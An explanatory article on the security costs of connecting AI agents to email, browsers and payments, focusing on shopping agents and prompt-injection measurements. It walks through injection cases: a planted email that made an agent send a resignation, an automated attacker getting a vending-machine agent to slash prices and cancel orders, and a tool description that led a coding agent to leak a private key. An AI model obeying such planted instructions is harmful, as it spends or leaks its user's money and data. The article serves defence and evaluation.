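# The security and safety costs of connecting AI agents to outside systems, and why companies held back agents that buy on their own

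## What it means to connect an agent to other systems

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps and takes actions in other systems. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A chatbot on its own produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent can also search the web, read a mailbox, edit a file or place an order, because a developer has connected it to the systems involved.

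Definitions of an AI agent still vary. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, gives a working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to carry out goal-directed tasks for a user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test to choose 30 prominent products to document. Given a general request without step-by-step instructions, a system had to make at least three tool calls by itself, and it had to be able to change things on a computer.

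A tool is a function or service that an agent can call, such as a search, a file store or a payment. Each tool lets an agent do more but also, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, increases its exposure to risk. An agent with access to email can find an old receipt, but it will also read whatever strangers send to that address. Those messages may include a prompt injection, which is an instruction that someone plants in material the agent reads to make it do something its user did not ask for. An agent with access to a payment card can complete a purchase for its owner, but it can also spend the owner's money on the wrong thing. Developers now connect agents to mail and files freely, but they have been much slower to let agents pay without asking. Purchasing is therefore a good case for examining the risks of connecting agents to other systems and whether the caution is sensible.

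### One shopping request

*Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025) gives a typical instruction for an agent that operates a web browser: find a certain pair of shoes for less than $50 and, if they turn up, buy them. Carrying out this one-sentence instruction takes many steps.

The language model takes in text, and often images, and returns text, so it cannot open a web page itself. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a short structured message that names a tool and fills in its inputs, in this case a search for the shoes. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. The model then picks a listing at $46 and returns another message to open its product page, which shows another $7 for shipping.

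The user didn't say whether "less than $50" includes shipping. Suppose the agent cautiously assumes it does, goes back to the results and finds the same pair for $44 delivered. It still needs a size, which it might get from a receipt in the user's email. It then puts the shoes in the cart, fills in the address and reaches the payment button. On every turn, the model reads what came back and chooses the next action, and the harness carries it out. The loop ends when the model returns an answer for the user instead of another tool call, or when the harness stops it.

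The user's sentence, the shop's product description and a stranger's review all reach the model as text in one running record, and the model chooses each action based on the whole record.

### The same request with nothing connected

A model without tools can still give some help with the shoes by suggesting where to look and what to check, but the user has to carry out each step. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) writes that "you become its hands". The user opens a shop, searches, copies the price, shipping cost and available sizes into the chat, and repeats this for the next shop. The user then looks for the old receipt and fills in the checkout form.

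If a user spends three minutes at each of four shops and five minutes on the receipt and the checkout, the task takes 17 minutes of their attention, compared with perhaps one minute to type the request and read the result. These figures are illustrative, and a practiced shopper would be faster. But they leave out the time lost to wrong guesses. According to Granados, a model that cannot see the current state of things fills the gaps by guessing, and a wrong guess can mislead a person for hours.

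The saving is modest for one pair of shoes but grows with the amount of material. Olvera (2025), in *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world*, gave Claude access to an email account and asked it to go through hundreds of messages and build a spreadsheet of recent Nobel Prize winners. Claude did so and caught some, but not all, of its own errors. Olvera then asked it to schedule a dinner with colleagues, and it got the start time wrong twice. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the episode still shows that a connected agent can save hours of copying and that someone has to check its work.

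### MCP, connectors and computer use

Developers connect agents to other systems in three main ways, which overlap in practice.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that agents use to discover and call outside tools. Before it existed, developers had to build an agent's tools from scratch each time. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released the protocol in November 2024. Olvera describes its original purpose as narrow, to let Claude's desktop app reach local files and simple tools. By the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined supported it. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) that the protocol's developer kits were downloaded more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold increase within the year.

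A shop that wants to serve agents this way runs an MCP server. The agent's software asks the server for its tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The model chooses from that list. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol's specification, gives an example in which one call creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, and later calls use that identifier to add items. The agent can read whatever the server sends back, but can change only what the server's tools allow. If the shop offers a tool for filling a basket but none for paying, the agent can't pay through that server, whatever instructions it receives.

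The server determines whose credentials, if any, the agent uses. Model Context Protocol (2025) makes login optional, so an agent may need no credentials to browse a public catalog. For anything private, the user typically logs in and consents, and the agent's side receives an access token, a string of characters that it must attach to every request. The token lets the agent act with the user's own authority, within limits set by scopes, which are labels for the kinds of action the token permits. The protocol also advises application developers to let a person refuse any tool call, but it doesn't prescribe how the application should ask.

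A connector is a ready-made link that gives an agent access to a user's account in another service. Many connectors run on MCP, but the user sees only a button and a login screen. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can search and read a user's Gmail, open attachments, and send, reply to and forward messages. It can also create and delete calendar events, and share, move or trash files in Google Drive. The user signs in with a Google account, and Claude can access only what that account can.

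Connectors have two kinds of control. One limits what the agent can do. On company plans, for example, an administrator can let Claude search and summarize email but block it from sending any, according to an Anthropic support page. The other only sets when the agent must ask for approval. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes settings that range from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and changing them doesn't affect the access an app already has. With the Google connectors, Claude asks before each action by default. In Auto mode, an automated check replaces most of these requests, but Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

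Computer use means operating a browser or desktop as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Its advantage is that it can work with shops that have built nothing for agents. The agent can read whatever is on the screen. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely* explains that Claude's browser extension takes screenshots of the active tab. In principle, an agent can also change anything the user could change on the same page with a mouse and keyboard, unless the developer restricts it or the shop blocks automated visitors.

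The credentials here usually take the form of a signed-in session, which a website recognizes by a cookie, a small piece of data in the browser. Products differ over whose session it is:

- The browser in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* runs on a separate computer and keeps its own cookies. The user signs in through a secure form, the model never receives the password, and the session stays open for later tasks until it expires.
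- A Chrome extension from the same company can work inside a session that the user has already opened, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.
- In Atlas, OpenAI's own browser, a user can also run the agent logged out, with none of the existing cookies, an option set out in OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*.

A session generally lets an agent do everything the customer can do on the site, whereas a token can be limited to reading orders, for example. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, observes that agents working through the screen bypass the controls that services have built into their software interfaces. OpenAI advises users to choose a connected app over the cloud browser when an app can do the job.

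### Delegated authority

In all these arrangements, the agent acts on delegated authority, meaning power the user has passed on to it. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes who is acting for whom from how much authority has been delegated, two things that a single login tends to blur.

When the agent presses the payment button, the shop's server receives a request with a valid session or token. The server can check that the credential is genuine, belongs to a customer and covers placing orders, and all three checks pass. It can't check the $50 ceiling, which exists only in the conversation between the user and the agent. If the agent orders $180 boots by mistake, or because an attacker induced it to, the shop receives the same kind of request it would receive from a customer who wanted them. Model Context Protocol similarly warns that stolen tokens let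 a thief send requests that "appear legitimate" to the service.

One problem is that the shop often cannot tell it is dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that only 7 of their 30 products published stable identifiers that websites could use to verify them, while 6 presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. A shop can use such a signature to verify where a request came from, but not to learn anything about the purchase itself.

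The obvious remedy is to put more information in the credential. South argues for tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that the record shows who acted and for whom. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that the user also sign a delegation token, which refers to both identities and can set out the scope of the agent's authority and when it expires. Payment companies have developed signed payment instructions on a similar principle. Existing login systems are a poor substitute. *AI Identity* (2026) contends that OAuth 2.0, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, pushes developers who apply it to agents unchanged toward bad designs, in which the agent either replays the user's own token or holds a fixed key with far more access than the task needs.

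Permissions are harder to control when one agent hands part of the job to another, such as when a shopping agent calls a separate checkout agent. Each handover should narrow the permissions. But according to *AI Identity*, no production-ready standard lets every service in such a chain trace the authority back to the person who started it.

Better credentials don't remove the older problem of turning the user's wishes into limits a machine can check. South contrasts a click on a button, which is a clear and auditable act, with an instruction in ordinary language, which the agent must interpret. For the shoes at $46 plus $7 shipping, a signed limit of $50 would settle what the agent may spend, but the agent would still have to judge whether the user wanted that color.

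### Five degrees of purchasing

"An agent that buys things" can describe arrangements with very different risks. It helps to sort them by how much the agent may do before checking with the user.

1. Comparing products. The agent reads listings and reports on them, and the user does the rest. It often needs no credentials.
2. Filling a cart. The agent selects the item, the size and the delivery option, and the user goes through checkout.
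3. Paying after confirmation. The agent prepares the order and stops. It completes the payment once the user has approved that particular payment.
4. Paying within preset limits. The user sets conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, a list of shops or a deadline, and the agent pays for anything that meets them without asking again.
5. Standing authority over an account. The agent can spend from the account as it judges best, with no approval for each payment and no narrow limit.

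Autonomous purchasing means that an agent completes a payment without the user approving that payment. Only paying within preset limits and having standing authority over an account qualify. An agent can work on its own for hours without purchasing autonomously.

Read literally, the request for shoes under $50 asks for autonomous purchasing, since it sets a price limit and tells the agent to go ahead. Products from the large developers commonly handle such a request more cautiously. OpenAI designed its cloud browser to ask for confirmation before a payment. It also requires separate confirmation for every financial transaction through connected apps, adding that a saved permission "is not standing permission to trade". Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* is stricter, listing purchases among the actions the browser agent may not take in any mode, although the product page, *Claude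 in Chrome*, describes purchases as waiting for the user's approval. In practice, many shoppers don't reach the approval step. Kahn (June 2026) reported in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* that, according to an industry panel, plenty of people were using AI to discover products, but a customer could not easily get an agent to complete the purchase.

Whether an agent has preset limits or standing authority depends on what enforces the limit. South describes policies, such as budgets, that a separate system enforces whatever the agent attempts, so they hold even when the agent has misread the request. A limit written only in the user's instructions works only as long as the agent follows it. An agent with a full card number and a request to stay under $50 therefore has something close to standing authority over the card.

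Letting an agent buy without asking may add little for the user over an agent that pays after confirmation. On the assumed figures for the shoes, nearly all of the 17 minutes are spent before payment, so an agent that asks first already saves most of that time, and the user needs only a few seconds to read the total and approve it. The extra gain comes mainly when the user isn't available to answer, such as when the price drops at three in the morning or tickets sell out before the user can find a phone.

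## How text on a web page can take over an agent

Before making a purchase, a shopping agent reads product descriptions, reviews and old emails, and strangers wrote nearly all of that text. Any of them can try to give the agent instructions through what they write, which is called prompt injection. If the attempt succeeds and the agent starts acting for the attacker, the agent has been hijacked.

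OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an automated attacker built by the company put an email in a user's inbox, with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. Later, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent came across the email, treated the text as an order and sent the resignation. It never wrote the out-of-office reply. An outsider who knew the user's email address could mount this kind of attack without a password or a break-in.

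Attackers don't even have to choose their victims. As Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains, a single text on a public web page or in a shared document can compromise any agent that processes it. (A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model.)

### Jailbreaks, phishing and software flaws

Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts meant to get around a model's refusal training and obtain harmful help. The person typing a jailbreak is the one misbehaving, whereas the user in the resignation example was the victim. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which covers an early browser agent, sorts the dangers by who is at fault: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, or a website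 that works against its visitor, as in prompt injection.

OpenAI uses "prompt injection" for two kinds of attack. In "direct" prompt injection, users try to override the instructions of whoever built the product. In "indirect" prompt injection, the instructions are in third-party content. Someone who lets an agent shop has to worry about the indirect attacks, which succeed far more often. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, so the direct rate doesn't show how often an agent might fail when it reads email.

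A person targeted by phishing has a chance to notice something odd, but a prompt injection can be invisible to the user. Anthropic gives the example of an email, apparently from a vendor, with instructions hidden in white text. The agent reads them like any other text, but the user can't see them, so being cautious about suspicious emails doesn't help.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that con artists practice on people. It reproduces an email that outside researchers sent to OpenAI in 2025. The email looks like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, but among ordinary tasks it asks for an employee's details and tells the reader's AI assistant that it is authorized to submit them to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked half the time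 when the user had asked the agent to research the day's emails.

An ordinary software flaw is a programmer's mistake, and a patch fixes it for everyone who installs it. During a prompt injection, every program may be working as intended when the harness fetches the page, the model reads it and the email tool sends a message. Developers can train the model to resist injected instructions, but they have no single faulty line of code to correct. Attackers can also tamper with the tools themselves, but that involves malicious code and requires other defenses.

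### Instructions and data in one stream

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. If a website pastes a visitor's name straight into a database command, a visitor can type a command into the name field and the database may run it. The standard remedy is to send the command and the name separately, so that the database treats the name as a name, whatever characters it contains. This remedy doesn't carry over to prompt injection.

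A language model receives one sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes the next token from the whole sequence. The harness marks where the user's request and a web page each begin, and developers train their models to give more weight to the user. But those marks are part of the same sequence and affect the output only through what the model learned in training. No separate mechanism inside the model stops words on a page from influencing the next action. Training can make it rare for a model to follow instructions on a page, but can't rule it out the way a database can rule out running a name as a command. OpenAI acknowledges that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult.

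A model trained to ignore every instruction on a web page would be useless as an agent. To buy shoes, for example, an agent has to follow the checkout page's instruction to choose a size first. Whether it should follow some other instruction depends on what the user wants, which the model has to judge from the same sequence of text that contains the instruction.

Filters that scan the text before the model reads it have this problem too. According to OpenAI, they usually miss well-developed attacks, because detecting one is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. The restructuring email, for example, would have been harmless if the company really had asked for those details.

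Firm guarantees have to come from outside the model, for example from giving the agent no way to pay.

### The confused deputy

Computer security calls this situation the "confused deputy" problem, a name that comes from a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. He described a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run, on a machine that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The customer had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the output overwrote the billing records.

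Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy" because it used the authority of the company that ran the machine to carry out a customer's directions. A hijacked shopping agent similarly uses the user's signed-in session to carry out directions from a product review. The shop checks the session and finds it valid, just as the operating system found that the compiler had permission.

Hardy's solution was that whoever names a file should also supply the permission to write to it. The customer didn't have permission to change the billing file, so the trick would have failed. This solution is harder to apply to a shopping agent, because users delegate shopping so that the agent can choose the shop, the listing and the price. If a dishonest seller plants text that steers the agent toward an overpriced pair of shoes, the purchase still falls within the user's permission to buy shoes.

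### Three ingredients for theft, and fewer for a payment

Under a test Willison proposed in 2025, an agent's connections become dangerous together when they give it access to private data, expose it to untrusted content, and let it send data out. An attacker can then plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes the agent look up something private and send it out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the three conditions is missing.

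Suppose the shopping agent can at first read only public shop pages. These are untrusted content, but the agent has no private data to leak, so a hijacking would mostly produce bad recommendations. Then the user connects a mailbox so the agent can find the old receipt with the shoe size. The agent now has access to private data and a new source of untrusted content, since anyone can send email to that address.

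An agent that can read the mailbox but not send from it may still have the third ingredient, a way to send data out, if it can open web addresses. A web address can carry information in its text, and the attacker's server receives that text when the agent opens the link. So a user who connects a mailbox only for reading may unknowingly give the agent all three ingredients, although each connection looked reasonable on its own. OpenAI has built a defense called Safe Url, which tries to detect when a link would pass on something from the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the link.

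The test is about stolen data, so it is too lenient for an agent that can pay. OpenAI uses more general terms from security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances. A payment button is a sink, so untrusted content and the power to pay are enough to cause a loss. For example, a hijacked agent that orders an overpriced pair of shoes harms its user without reading a private file or sending out a secret. If the shop has already stored the card, the agent doesn't need to see the card number either.

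### A test on a live vending machine

In 2026, OpenAI tried this on Vendy, a working business agent that Andon Labs had built to manage a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The attacker was GPT-Red, a language model that OpenAI had trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes how the company trained the model alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and still finished their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

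For the vending machine test, OpenAI gave GPT-Red a description of the system and a simulated agent that closely matched the real one, Vendy. GPT-Red could attack the simulated agent, see which tools that agent called and revise the attacks. It then used the results on Vendy and achieved all three of its goals. It got Vendy to cut the price of an expensive item in stock to $0.50, the lowest price allowed, and to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50. It also got another customer's order canceled.

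None of these goals required stealing data. An agent running a vending machine has to be able to set prices, order stock and cancel orders, and GPT-Red turned those powers against the owner and another customer. If the machine's software enforces the minimum price, an owner who had set it near cost would have lost far less, however persuasive the attack.

This was one demonstration on one agent, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed. GPT-Red also had advantages that few criminals would have, above all a faithful copy of the system to practice on. But the attacks developed on the copy also worked on the real system, so an attacker who can build a good enough imitation may be able to practice without being detected. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and said that tests of new safeguards were under way.

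### Measuring attack success

Testers measure how easily attackers can hijack an agent by building scenarios. Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary task, lets an attacker control some of the text the agent will read, and defines a harmful goal, such as making the agent send a private file to a stranger. The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal.

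A developer could truthfully report either the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did, and the two figures can be very different. In one of the coding tests that Anthropic reports for Opus 5, the attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Only 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000, but those successes were spread over 13 scenarios, about a third of the total.

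It is easy to test a model against a fixed list of old attacks, but the model may have learned to resist them and still fall for a new one. Developers therefore also use adaptive attackers, which revise their text in response to what the model does. Anthropic thinks its adaptive tests give the attacker an advantage, since real attackers usually can't practice on the exact system they mean to attack, and repeated attempts raise the risk of detection.

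The success rate of attacks can also depend heavily on the attacker's skill. OpenAI had human testers and GPT-Red, an automated attacker, attack the same model, GPT-5.1, in a copy of an existing set of scenarios. The humans found a successful attack in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. When Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.5, it wrote that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. That no longer seems safe to assume, and a low success rate in human testing may reflect the testers' limits more than the model's resistance to attack.

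Finally, developers can test the model alone or together with its safeguards. Anthropic uses two main kinds of safeguards. Probes inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. In some products, auto mode adds a classifier, a program that blocks proposed actions that look dangerous. An attack on those products has to get past both the probes and the classifier.

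### From Operator to Claude Opus 5

In January 2025, OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt injection scenarios. Without mitigations, the agent was susceptible in 62% of them. Written instructions to the model reduced this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible in 23%. OpenAI had chosen scenarios that older versions of the model had failed, so the figures probably overstate how often an average attack would work. OpenAI staff also reviewed the remaining failures by hand and found only one that seriously worried them, which a separate monitor caught.

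That monitor paused the agent when it detected a possible injection on the screen. It caught 99% of 77 attempts and interrupted 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. Shortly before, it had been catching 79%, but OpenAI updated it within a day after testers discovered new attacks in a single session.

Anthropic tested its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. The company called even a 1% rate a "meaningful risk".

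Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. VentureBeat reported from the system card that every attack failed in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The last two figures are probably shares of test scenarios, because they match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests of computer use have 14 scenarios.

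The table below gives figures from the July 2026 system card for the later models Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Both models used extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards were probes, and the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser test, the safeguard was auto mode, and the attacker had 10 attempts per scenario.

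| Setting and model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
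| Browser, Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 did much better than Opus 4.8 in all three settings. In the browser, though, almost all of Opus 4.8's protection came from the safeguards, which reduced the number of scenarios attackers broke from most of them to one.

A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to hijack. In the same browser test without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, and 0.93% against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. Developers seem to make models resistant to hijacking by training for it, and that resistance can lag as other abilities improve.

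### Comparing developers

Developers use different scenarios in their internal tests, so it is risky to compare the results. The security firm Gray Swan built a common benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers, using attacks that contestants wrote in public competitions. The attacks' harmful goals include unintended financial transactions. The version in the July card had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which Gray Swan selected because they had worked on several models.

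On this benchmark, an attacker with a single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.2% against Opus 5, and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the rates were 5.5%, 2.0%, and 20.0%, respectively. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and other companies' models as released to the public, possibly with safeguards on, so the setup didn't favor Anthropic in that respect.

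OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 in two other versions, Terra and Luna. TechRepublic reports that in OpenAI's internal tests of indirect attacks, Luna was the hardest to hijack at 2.94%, followed by Terra at 3.32% and Sol at 3.77%. The order was reversed on Gray Swan's benchmark with 15 attempts, where Luna was the easiest to hijack at 43.9%, followed by Terra at 30.4% and Sol at 20.0%. A company that read only one set of results before choosing a model for a purchasing agent could pick the one that did worst on the other.

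In September 2026 both companies published new results. OpenAI reported that 0.21% of indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra in its internal test, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On an enlarged Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra with its safeguards on, compared with 27.0% for Sol.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a 1.0% success rate for an almost identical set of attacks on Fable 5.1 without safeguards specific to prompt injection. Nearly all of the remaining weakness was in operating graphical interfaces. The rate after 15 attempts was 4.1% there, 0.3% in coding and zero with ordinary tools. This matters for shopping because an agent has to operate the graphical interface of any shop that has built nothing for agents. Anthropic announced a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in November (*Claude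 Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

The September card also has new, worse figures for Opus 5. Its rate on the Gray Swan benchmark after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8%, though the model hadn't changed. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and several hundred attacks to the test, and Anthropic now required outside testers to leave on its classifiers for dangerous topics, which pass some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.

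That arrangement can unexpectedly weaken an agent. In one coding test, 9.26% of attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded, but Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Customers who think they are using the newest model may have the security of an older one for part of the task.

Gray Swan had also found that some results in earlier cards were labeled "without thinking" although the models had been thinking. In the computer-use test, the reported success rate of attacks against Opus 5 without thinking was 0.39% in July and 3.57% in September. The fallback to Opus 4.8 may explain some of the difference, but a shopper comparing two products by their published rates could not have noticed the mislabeling.

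### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Opus 5 in July, *p* was 0.002, so the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts should be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3.0%. The reported figure was 2.0%.

Rounding could explain part of the difference. A reported 0.2% could be as low as 0.15%, which would give 2.2% after 15 attempts. But the same gap appears for other models, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it is much too large for rounding to explain.

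| Model and version of the Gray Swan benchmark | 1 attempt, reported | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 3.1% | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, July | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, July | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, September | 0.4% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1, September | 0.1% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If 27 of the 28 scenarios were impossible to break, an average success rate of 0.2% per attempt would mean that attempts on the remaining one succeeded 5.6% of the time. After 15 attempts, the attacker would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in that scenario, and the average over all 28 would be 2.1%, close to what Anthropic reported. The real distribution is surely less extreme, but the example shows how a low average can hide a task in which the attacker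 will probably succeed after repeated attempts.

The longer tests fit this explanation. If every attempt on Opus 5 in the coding test had the same 0.56% chance of success, 200 attempts would have broken about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Against Opus 4.6, single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time, so 200 independent attempts would have been practically certain to succeed in every case, yet they failed in about a fifth of them. Some tasks can be broken in a few attempts, while others remain secure after almost any number. The average success rate doesn't show which kind of task buying shoes resembles, which is what matters to a shopper.

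An attack that reaches many agents once may be a greater danger than repeated attempts on one person. Suppose an attacker puts text on a page that 100,000 agents read, and it has a 0.1% chance of hijacking each one. The expected number of hijackings is 100, though each victim faces only one attempt. The actual number could be much higher or lower, because many of those agents run the same model, and text that works on one may well work on the others. An attacker can also test the text in advance and publish only a version that works.

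The chance that an ordinary purchase goes wrong depends on both these figures and how often agents encounter an attack, and most product pages don't contain one.

### What zero successes can show

In the July card's browser test with auto mode on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was optimistic in its title but made clear that the result held only with auto mode on.

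Zero successes in a limited number of trials don't prove that the true rate is zero. Suppose the 129 scenarios were a random sample of the situations in which an agent might meet an attack. If attackers could break 2.3% of those situations, a sample of 129 would still contain no successes about 5% of the time, because 0.977^129 is about 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, the result therefore rules out only rates above about 2.3%. The attacker's ten attempts at each scenario have too much in common to count as separate evidence, so we can't use the lower limit of about 0.23% that 1,290 separate trials would give.

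The scenarios weren't a random sample, however. In some ways they were harder on the agent than ordinary browsing, since professional testers wrote the attacks and Anthropic selected environments in which the agent was certain to see them. They may also have been too easy in another way. For the September version of the test, which had 110 scenarios, Anthropic explained that the testers had developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then applied them to newer ones. Again no attack got past auto mode on Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. This is good evidence that those attacks no longer work, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who studies the new model and its safeguards and writes new attacks against them.

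A coding test in the same card gives an idea of how much that can matter. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, then ran this stronger version on the same 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 without probes, the share of successful attempts rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. With probes it rose from 0.39% to 18.21%, and the attacker broke all 40 scenarios at least once. Against Fable 5.1, the new attacker succeeded in 56.87% of attempts without probes and 12.80% with them, but all its successes without probes came from requests that Opus 4.8 had answered.

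Anthropic considers this a stress test, with conditions far more favorable than real attackers can expect, because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it then attacked. That is a fair caveat about the absolute figures, but it doesn't explain the rise, because the older attacker had also trained on those 40 scenarios. The main change was that the newer attacker was better.

### Falling rates and an unsolved problem

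In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams and social engineering. Measured attack success rates have fallen far since then. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect prompt injection, the rate fell by a factor of 18 between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's browser agent withstood every attack in a test where an earlier model without safeguards had failed in most scenarios.

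The falls in attack success rates are real progress, and it is no longer accurate to say that nearly any hidden text can take over an agent. An amateur who copies an old attack from the internet will now usually fail against the best-protected products. But the later figures don't contradict OpenAI's statement about whether the problem can disappear. The model still receives the user's request and the attacker's text in one stream. The new safeguards are mostly classifiers that learned from examples, so they can make mistakes too. On the same scenarios, a better attacker raised the success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%.

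A small and uncertain failure rate may be acceptable for software that only summarizes web pages. For an agent that makes payments, it depends on how much one failure can cost. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie and the worker will sometimes believe them, so a separate system limits how much the worker can refund. A spending limit that a shopping agent can't change caps losses in the same way, even from an attack that nobody has seen before.

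## Malicious code and tampered tools

Malicious code is software written to do harm, and an agent may install, run or call it. Unlike a prompt injection, it can work without influencing the model. Suppose the user of the shopping agent adds a parcel-tracking tool written to copy the user's order history to another server. The model sends a tracking number and gets back a delivery date. The theft takes place inside the tool, so no suspicious text reaches the model.

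Attacks succeed less often against newer models, but this gives limited protection against malicious code. Such code runs with the permissions of the agent, or of a tool the agent trusts, however well developers have trained the model. Attackers have four main routes: hiding instructions in a tool's description, altering a trusted tool in an update, exploiting a flaw in the connecting software, or getting the agent to download and run something harmful. The model may refuse hidden instructions and suspicious downloads, but it usually can't detect a malicious update or a flaw in the connecting software.

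### Hidden instructions in a tool's description

The model reads each tool's full description from an MCP server, while the user often sees only a short summary. *MCP Security Notification*, published by the security company Invariant Labs on April 1, 2025, demonstrated how a dishonest server could exploit this difference. The researchers built a tool that added two numbers and connected it to Cursor, a popular coding agent. The agent followed additional instructions in the tool's description to read a settings file and a private key on the user's computer and pass their contents along in a spare input field.

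Cursor asked for confirmation before running the tool, but its dialog didn't show the full input, so a user could approve the addition without seeing the key. A confirmation prompt before a payment has the same weakness if it doesn't show exactly what the agent is about to send.

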